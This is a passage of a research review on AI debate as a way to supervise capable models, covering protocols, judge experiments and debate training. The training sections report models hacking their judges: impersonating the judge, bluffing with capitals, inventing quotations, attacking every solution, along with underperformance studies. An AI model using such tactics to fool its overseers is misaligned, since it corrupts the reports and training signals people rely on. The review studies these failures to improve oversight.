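Irving agreed with her, adding that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem and that he wanted more debates between people and better datasets. His colleague Jacob Pfau was less willing to concede. He argued that the result should be significant to anyone who had not realised that obfuscation threatens only the honest side's ability to win. To test how often stable arguments exist, he suggested debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof hidden from the judge. The debaters would have to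 argue about what makes a proof natural, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

Barnes has the better of this exchange, since the 2020 problem was about telling honest arguments from dishonest ones.

Other readers questioned the assumptions. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the proof assumes both have the same knowledge, as copies of one model would, and that a stronger Alice could find arguments that Bob couldn't handle. Another worried that Alice, who writes the subclaims, could exploit a consistent bias in the judge, such as a tendency to disbelieve anything that sounds negative. Irving called this a big issue. Debate is a shortcut for a much longer process of human judgement, so it can't be expected to correct a wrong answer which that process would give.

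The title has not changed, although the 2026 abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem. In August 2026 Irving said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

### Ninety-nine papers

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same stable problems, in which Bob no longer has to estimate probabilities. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true, and her answers must support her conclusion under a rule everyone accepted at the start. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim.

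Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that is true if most of the 99 published papers on a topic are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is in fact false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, or about a quarter. Even without knowing which ones they are, Bob has about a 96% chance of finding at least one if he checks ten of the 66 at random.

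If Alice says 50 papers support the claim, one false paper among them is enough to overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest that must be false if she is wrong | Chance that one random check finds a false one | Sensitivity (ρ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
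| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is one divided by the chance of success. For other ways of combining subclaims, Bob solves an optimisation problem to find the corresponding number and the best probabilities for picking subclaims. Complexity theorists call this number fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate.

The rules set an upper limit on ρ. With a limit of 4, Alice may argue from 66 papers but not from 60. If exactly 60 papers support the claim, she will lose despite being right, unless she can find another argument. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural when every paper requires a fuzzy judgement. A majority of 50 to 49 would be a poor reason to believe the claim if readers might have misjudged a few papers, but a majority of 60 to 39 is harder to dismiss.

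The savings grow as the debate gets deeper. Suppose Alice supports each claim with 99 subclaims, for three levels, so that the bottom level has 99³, or 970,299, claims. If ρ is at most 4 in every split, Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of following a lie down each level, and so at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. He will usually miss the lie in a single debate, but if the debate is repeated 190 times, he will catch a wrong answer about 95% of the time.

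| Method | Subclaims that Alice has to answer | Claims that people judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People check the whole bottom level | None | 970,299 |
| Doubly-efficient debate | About 970,000 | 1 |
| Sensitivity-based debate, repeated 190 times | At most about 56,000 | 190 |

If every split were as sensitive as the one with 50 papers, the chance of success would be 1 in 125,000 per debate, and nearly all of the advantage would disappear.

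### Guarantees for each question

Prover-estimator debate has an average-case guarantee. If training works, Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly, but the theorem doesn't show which ones she gets wrong, and they could include the important ones. The conditions are also strict. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, guaranteeing that Alice is right on 95% of questions requires her to have a stable argument on all but about one question in 25,600, and to be able to answer all the subclaims on all but about the same fraction.

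Sensitivity-based debate has a worst-case guarantee for each individual question. If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob has at least the stated chance of catching her, whatever she does. If her answer is right and she has a suitable argument, she always wins.

The two protocols also have different training requirements. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. The theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend giving Bob several training updates for each of Alice's, so that he can keep up. In the newer protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

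### A limit on asking people questions

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They imagine the judge and an honest Bob working together as a single checker. The checker sees Alice's entire tree of claims but can learn whether a claim at the bottom is true only by consulting the oracle.

The proof compares a world where Alice's conclusion is true with one where people would answer a small set of the bottom claims differently, just enough to make the conclusion false. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and there are d levels, one can always choose this set so that a checker who asks m questions has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of asking about a claim in it. A checker that doesn't ask about any of these claims can't tell the two worlds apart. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a checker needs at least 58 questions to be right 95% of the time in both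 worlds. The protocol's 190 repetitions are of the same order of magnitude.

Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this limit even though it needs only one human answer. The limit also counts Bob's predictions of human answers, and the protocol requires him to make one for every step.

The same condition allows a checker to do without an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed single-prover protocols for computations that still give the right answer when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. Li and colleagues show that this tolerance for errors is a special case of low sensitivity, though the single-prover method requires everyone to fix the whole computation in advance. Removing the opponent is less surprising given that, in sensitivity-based debate, Bob needs to understand how Alice's argument fits together but not whether any of it is true.

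That leaves most of Bob's ability unused. He can solve the same problems as Alice, and Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use this, perhaps by exploiting the limits of what Alice can compute. Another possibility is to stop treating human judgement as a complete black box, although nobody can read its code as the classic theorems require. For claims that depend on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose requiring debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a computer rather than a person checks each line, and to debate only the fuzzier ones.

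## Judges who see the whole problem or already hold a view, 2024–2026

A debater can help a judge who hasn't read a story just by quoting it. But someone supervising a very capable model may have every relevant document and still be unable to tell whether the model's answer is right. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this situation in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In most of their tasks, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model.

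### Nine tasks and four model judges

Kenton and colleagues turned existing tests into questions with two possible answers and took 128 questions from each of nine tasks:

- **Hidden text (three tasks).** Only the debaters saw the text, which was a story, a Wikipedia article or an expert's explanation of a very hard science question.
- **Nothing hidden (five tasks).** These covered exam questions from many subjects, school mathematics, logic, common misconceptions, and the same hard science questions without the explanation.
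- **Images (one task).** The debaters and the judge saw the same pictures.

The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, both when the text was hidden and when it wasn't. This is only mildly encouraging, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. A harder test is whether debate beats letting the judge answer alone. On the five tasks with nothing hidden, the results were:

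| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly higher |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the debaters, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as they were. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro come closest to the judges debate is meant for, and they gained little or nothing. On the hidden-text tasks, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but all four did better when they could read the text themselves.

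The researchers read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. Six of these had ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit its answer.

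Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training is partly responsible, because developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge debates. They suggest training models specifically as judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no difference or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better reasoning.

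Neither cutting debates from three rounds to one nor having debaters pick the most persuasive of four drafts made a significant difference. The second result is a mildly bad sign for debate as a training method, since training would also make debaters more persuasive. More capable debaters led judges to the truth slightly more often, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found with stories, and it was hard to see on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge.

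### When the model chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues also tested the kind of consultancy proposed in *Open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. They compared it with "open debate", in which one debater chooses an answer and its opponent defends the other answer.

Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the right answer on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the questions about images. A judge could match those scores by always agreeing with the consultant, and the judges came fairly close to doing that, whether the consultant was right or wrong. In open debate, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was therefore no better than in open consultancy, and on the hidden-text tasks it was worse.

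Judges with similar overall accuracy can approve very different numbers of wrong answers, which matters because training would reinforce whatever they approve. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. One judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Another accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Both give the correct verdict about 77 times, but the first approves about 14 wrong answers and the second about six.

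The researchers built both open conditions by selecting from sessions they had already run, so the two debaters could never choose the same answer.

### Code and logic puzzles

In their 2026 experiments, Elasky and colleagues let one model, the proposer, write its own solution to a problem and let another, the critic, decide whether to agree. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then labelled the solution right or wrong. They compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

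They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Hidden tests determined whether a program was right, and a puzzle solution had to match the hidden target grid exactly.

The researchers measured the judge's labels by macro-F1 because a judge can get a high accuracy score just by approving everything. For each of the two labels, "right" and "wrong", F1 is

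2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of solutions that the judge correctly gave this label, b is the number that it wrongly gave this label, and c is the number that should have received the label but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", which average to a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge that approves 60 of the right solutions and rejects 20 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 0.76.

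The table gives the gain from debate over consultancy in hundredths of macro-F1. The last two columns show how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict, according to a review of its written reasoning.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
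| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two. The gain for the large Qwen pairing shrank to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions. The original instructions had told the judge to be very sceptical, which mainly made it worse at judging consultancies. The researchers consider 7.3 points the more reliable figure.

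In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often after a debate than after a consultancy, and they rejected right solutions about equally often after both. Adding a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate solution, did not have this effect in either Qwen pairing.

### What a critic has to offer

All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but debate helped in only three of the five pairings. Elasky and colleagues concluded that two conditions must both hold for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the solution without the critique. The judge must also check the critic's objection rather than just summarise it. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped, and neither held in the other two.

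In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a debate that helped the judge reject a faulty program. The problem asked for a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The proposer's program treated a request as impossible only if s was smaller than n, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. With three nodes, the minimum is 5, from a root with two branches (3 + 1 + 1). Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample cases and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the program would accept this impossible request, and rejected the program.

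In one failed debate, the proposer's program gave the wrong result for n = 0, and the critic told the judge. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0, which the program did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection.

The critic's first message produced all of the measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and that message agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the whole debate. One independent critique therefore seems to be enough for labelling a finished solution, and it takes less compute than a debate. The experiment did not test whether rebuttals are useful in training.

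The researchers also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. Macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancies and stayed at about 0.84 in debates, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The critic had mostly been making up for the judge's weakness. A developer with a stronger judge might as well use it, but no stronger judge will exist when the debaters are the most capable models available.

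Five pairings are too few to establish the explanation, which Elasky and colleagues developed after seeing the results. The three successful pairings also contain the most capable models, so general ability may account for much of the difference.

Errors in an answer key can also distort such experiments. On an earlier programming test called BigCodeBench, the same researchers found that judges approved 90% of failing programs after a debate and only 30% after seeing the program alone. The cause was errors in the test. One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including both ends. January 1 to January 10 is ten days, but the answer key had nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge approved them, but they counted as failures. A review flagged problems in 57% of the test's 1,140 tasks.

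In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) had model judges look for deliberate flaws in AI safety research and found little or no benefit from debate. This is a setback for the hope that critics will also help with work that has no answer key, such as research proposals.

### COVID-19 claims

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that judges would side with what they already believed, whatever the debaters said. Stories and programming problems can't test this, because hardly anyone has strong opinions about an alien ship in a story or the subtrees in a programming problem.

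Many people have strong opinions about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about it were true. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. Someone who firmly believes in masks, for example, may reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block airborne germs less well than surgical masks.

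Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating. They answered again after either following a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o or talking to a single GPT-4o consultant. They could ask questions in both conditions. The models had reference articles to cite, so they could supply facts as well as arguments. Each condition had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
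| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The mainstream group and the sceptics both became about 7 percentage points more accurate after a debate. Consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics somewhat more accurate. The difference between the sceptics' final scores in debate and consultancy was not statistically significant.

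Consultants did most of their harm by changing judges' minds. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 49.3% of the time, and only 39.5% of the time among judges with mainstream views. These judges were too easy to persuade, which is nearly the opposite of the 2018 worry. Having an opponent argue against the wrong answer protected them somewhat. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of their consultancies but only 8.6% of their debates.

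The worry looks more justified for confident judges. Judges who started a debate with the wrong answer ended with the right one 61.5% of the time if their initial confidence was 40% or less, but only 33.3% of the time if it was above 70%. Some of this difference may arise because confident mistakes tend to involve more misleading claims.

Judges were also overconfident after both procedures. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

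The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, so someone's general view of COVID-19 did little to predict which claims they would get wrong.

### Beliefs about unfamiliar technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tied each question more closely to a general belief. They wrote 100 questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research. In fact, the policy restricted an existing market. About half the participants started with the wrong general belief.

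The study had 507 participants, each of whom took part in only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier debates. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, a statistically significant improvement. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Another group read a debate about one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests they had learned something general, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

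People guessing between two possible answers are right half of the time on average. This group started well below that, at 41.3%, so some of the improvement could come from people who guessed badly the first time and guessed again. With about 100 people per condition, 57.6% isn't clearly above 50%. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, the accuracy of judges who had read a debate rose from 61.3% to 74.0%.

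In both studies, debate changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and Rahman and colleagues found this among sceptics as well as people with mainstream views. This suggests that people don't believe only what they want to hear. But the judges may not have wanted their mistaken answers to be true. Few people can have cared much about aviation policy in the 1970s, for example. The debaters also didn't know what the human judges believed, so they couldn't appeal to a particular judge's prejudices.

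### Model judges with and without assigned beliefs

Rahman and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the judge. It was right 69.8% of the time after debates, about the same as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when they told it to take on the background and beliefs of one of the participants and the debaters also knew about that persona. But in debates, the judge with a persona agreed with human verdicts on the same claims only about two thirds of the time, which is a reason to doubt that such a model can stand in for a person in these experiments.

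Carro and colleagues found no consistent effect on model judges. The following results are for judges with no assigned belief:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, which left them little room to improve.

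The researchers then instructed model judges to start from a true or a false general belief. With the false belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers had told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view and also to change their minds if the debate gave them good reasons. The results may therefore show how each model handles conflicting instructions more than how it revises a belief.

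Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak to evaluate their arguments. Kenton and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since both their weakest judge and the judge that matched the debaters did worse with debate. The idea is tentative because Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap in ability separately from other differences between judges.

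### Panels of judges

Using several judges might cancel out some of their errors. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining the answers of people who had read the same kind of debate, without any discussion among them. The accuracy of a majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any procedure they tried with people.

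Part of this larger gain comes from majority voting itself. If three judges decide independently, their majority is right 64.8% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Voting therefore lowers a group's accuracy before a debate, when most people are wrong, and raises it afterwards. The votes after debates were only about one to four points more accurate than individual judges, who were right 61.3% of the time.

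Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people read a debate and then talked for 3 to 10 minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. People who discussed the question with two models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

Panels of seven model judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for copies in the majority. Requiring the panel to agree raised the minority's rate to 53.8% and lowered the panel's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority were also more likely to change their answer if they had started with a true general belief than if they had started with a false one.

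Discussion did raise the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. But those judges also had different personas, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the gain came from the variety of models or of personas.

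## Training models to debate, 2023–2026

In nearly every experiment so far, researchers prompted existing models to debate and measured whether the transcript helped a judge. These experiments can't test the 2018 proposal, which is about what models learn when they are rewarded for winning, because the debaters aren't trained on the judge's verdicts.

Debate can help a judge and still fail as a training method. If a judge tends to believe confident language, prompted debaters may not exploit this much, but a model trained on thousands of the judge's verdicts will probably learn to exploit it. Conversely, a critic that adds nothing to the judge's accuracy at first may still keep the other model from learning to fool the judge later.

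Training also changes the main measure of success to whether the model's opening answers become more accurate, because developers would keep only those answers.

### Debates about stories the judge couldn't read

Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt to train models to debate, with debaters and a judge based on Claude 2. Each debater wrote one argument about a story without seeing its opponent's argument, because earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents. The reward for an argument was the judge's score for the answer it defended minus the score for the other answer.

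Radhakrishnan trained the judge alongside the debaters, on the correct answers to 1,586 questions. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. These figures are averages over debaters of many different strengths, so the improvement came from training the judge. The debaters learned to win more often, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

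Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael found such a link a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo already trained on human verdicts from earlier studies, and they did not train it further. The debater, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate transcripts from those studies and then debated against itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each one. The researchers used the judge's average confidence at the end of each branch to determine which speech worked better, then trained the debater to make that speech more likely.

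The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants mostly repeated their own quotations. The debaters that won most often with the trained judge also won most often with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to persuade one particular judge.

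In both studies, the researchers assigned each debater an answer. The results therefore can't show whether models that choose their own answers learn to choose true ones.

### A generator, a critic and a fixed judge

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reported an experiment in which the model did choose its own answer. (Kenton had also led Google DeepMind's 2024 study of weak judges.) A single network played both Alice, the generator, and Bob, the critic:

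1. Alice solves a mathematics problem.
2. Bob reads her solution and writes a critique.
3. A weaker model reads both and judges whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times, and Alice's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in her favour. Bob's reward is 1 − r.

If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Both can reason privately before they write. In each training step, about half of the examples teach the network to play Alice and the rest teach it to play Bob, while the judge stays the same throughout.

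The network was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The network solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge, as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises it.

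The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure progress. They compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which Alice's solution goes straight to the same judge. They also trained a model on the true answers, which gave a rough upper limit.

To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c)),

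where a is the number of right answers that the judge accepts, b the wrong answers it accepts, c the right answers it rejects, and d the wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores about 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 60 of them, along with 10 wrong ones, has a coefficient of 0.52. If Alice learns to fool the judge into accepting all 70 right answers and 25 of the 30 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.35. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 75%, so the coefficient shows the problem more clearly. Kenton and colleagues count a falling coefficient as reward hacking.

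| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems | What happened after the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLAIF | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near the peak |
| Training on the true answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The judge's coefficient fell steadily under RLAIF while Alice's reward kept rising, but it took much longer to fall under debate. Debate's peak accuracy was only 2.1 points higher than RLAIF's, though this closed about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between RLAIF and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

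They consider the lack of a decline more important than the higher peak. On a task without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

### How the judge came to be fooled

Alice learned some crude tricks under RLAIF, such as inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

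With Bob as an opponent, Alice did not learn to impersonate anyone, although she still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out unjustified steps, which often convinced the judge. He also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won him a majority of the verdicts.

Tricks of this kind may spread quickly during training because they work on almost any problem. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training problems, models trained on the true answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap was smaller for models trained against the judge. Learning to persuade a judge evidently carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics, so a small number of exploitable problems might do a lot of damage.

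Two changes to RLAIF did not help. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her accuracy. These failures make it less likely that any small improvement to the judge's task would have worked as well as debate.

Some of the delay in hacking under debate may come from slower learning. To keep debate training stable, the researchers reduced the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. Slower learning would not so easily explain the higher peak or the differences in what Alice learned.

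### Word limits

Bob had no word limit in the first trials. His critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced his reward in proportion to any excess. His private reasoning was not limited. Training went about equally well under all three limits.

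Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads players to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Even with the restrictions, Bob tried to manipulate the judge with bold type, capital letters and claims of a catastrophic flaw. In most runs, he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because every concession reduced his reward. He behaved the same way when prompted to present the strongest evidence against Alice.

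Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of the facts. They would accept lies from Bob if these led to better solutions from Alice. They are less comfortable with the word limits, which prevent long bluffs but also long explanations of subtle errors. Wei Dai objected in 2018 that short statements would favour answers a debater can defend briefly. A limit on the critic alone could instead let Alice get away with errors that take a long time to explain.

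Bob's helpfulness was limited by more than his ability to find errors. In a separate experiment, the researchers stopped training Alice and trained Bob on the true answers. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when he was rewarded for doing so himself, but improved only slowly when he was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have been too unlikely to change its verdict.

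The judge was also hard to persuade because it was instructed to rule on the final answer, which can be right even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. When Bob exposed a faulty step, the judge might still have had to solve the whole problem to reach a verdict, which is work that debate is supposed to spare it.

### Weaker judges

Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge was then unlikely to solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on what Alice and Bob wrote. The judge's coefficient fell fastest under RLAIF, more slowly under debate, and most slowly when Alice could also reply to Bob's critique. With that extra round, Alice was almost as accurate as she had been in shorter debates under the stronger judge. The extra round had made no difference under the stronger judge.

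This is encouraging because the debaters' ability partly made up for the judge's weakness. The transcripts are less encouraging, since they show Bob inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accusing her of misreading the problem, and Alice replying with capital letters and accusations of her own. The judge still paid more attention to mathematical details in the longer debates.

The researchers also tried telling Alice to give wrong answers. At first Alice did, and sometimes even mentioned the instruction in the solution. After training, Alice ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as without it. An instruction is probably easier to train away than a habit the model has already learned. Brown, Kirch and colleagues set models up to underperform on certain topics and found, in separate experiments, that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the models'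 recovery.

Judge hacking also depends on how good the judge is. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics without debate. With one small judge, a model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%. With a much larger judge, accuracy stayed at 33% and acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%. Wang argues that the judge's own skill determines how thoroughly a model can fool it, and questions whether the gap in ability between model and judge determines how quickly hacking develops. The experiment covered only 12 combinations of model and judge and could not separate the two explanations statistically. In all but one combination, the judge was also at least as large as the model being trained.

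Developers can also use penalties during training to discourage a model from fooling its judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that fooled a small judge by adding brackets and HTML tags, even though the judge could see the correct answer. Either of two penalties prevented most of this. One, also used in RLHF, discourages the model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The other discourages it from settling where small changes to the model cause large changes in reward. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working better than constraints like these as models improve, because the critic improves along with the generator, but they did not test this by comparing the methods.

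### Critics that mislead the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result from a similar experiment. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, they trained an open Qwen3 model on harder questions from the MATH benchmark, using a weaker Llama model with 8 billion parameters as the judge. With this judge, solutions became more accurate under debate than under RLAIF, though less accurate than with training on the true answers. When the judge was a copy of the Qwen3 model, the methods gave similar results.

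In the four-turn debates, the weaker judge's reliability fell sharply after the first 50 training steps because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. It also learned to say at first that a solution seemed correct, then attack it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The stronger judge showed the same trend, but more slowly.

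The solutions kept improving because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose right solutions usually earn 0.9 and wrong ones 0.4, and the critic's tricks reduce these rewards to 0.3 and 0.1. Alice loses most debates, but a right solution still earns more than a wrong one, so training favours it. If the critic became so persuasive that every solution earned 0, Alice would learn nothing.

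| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's skill at the start | Well below its potential | Near the top of the benchmark, until the researchers cut its reasoning short |
| Maximum length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Accuracy of solutions under debate | Rose, then stayed near its peak | Rose |
| Judge's reliability under debate | Held up for a long time | Fell, mostly because it rejected right solutions |

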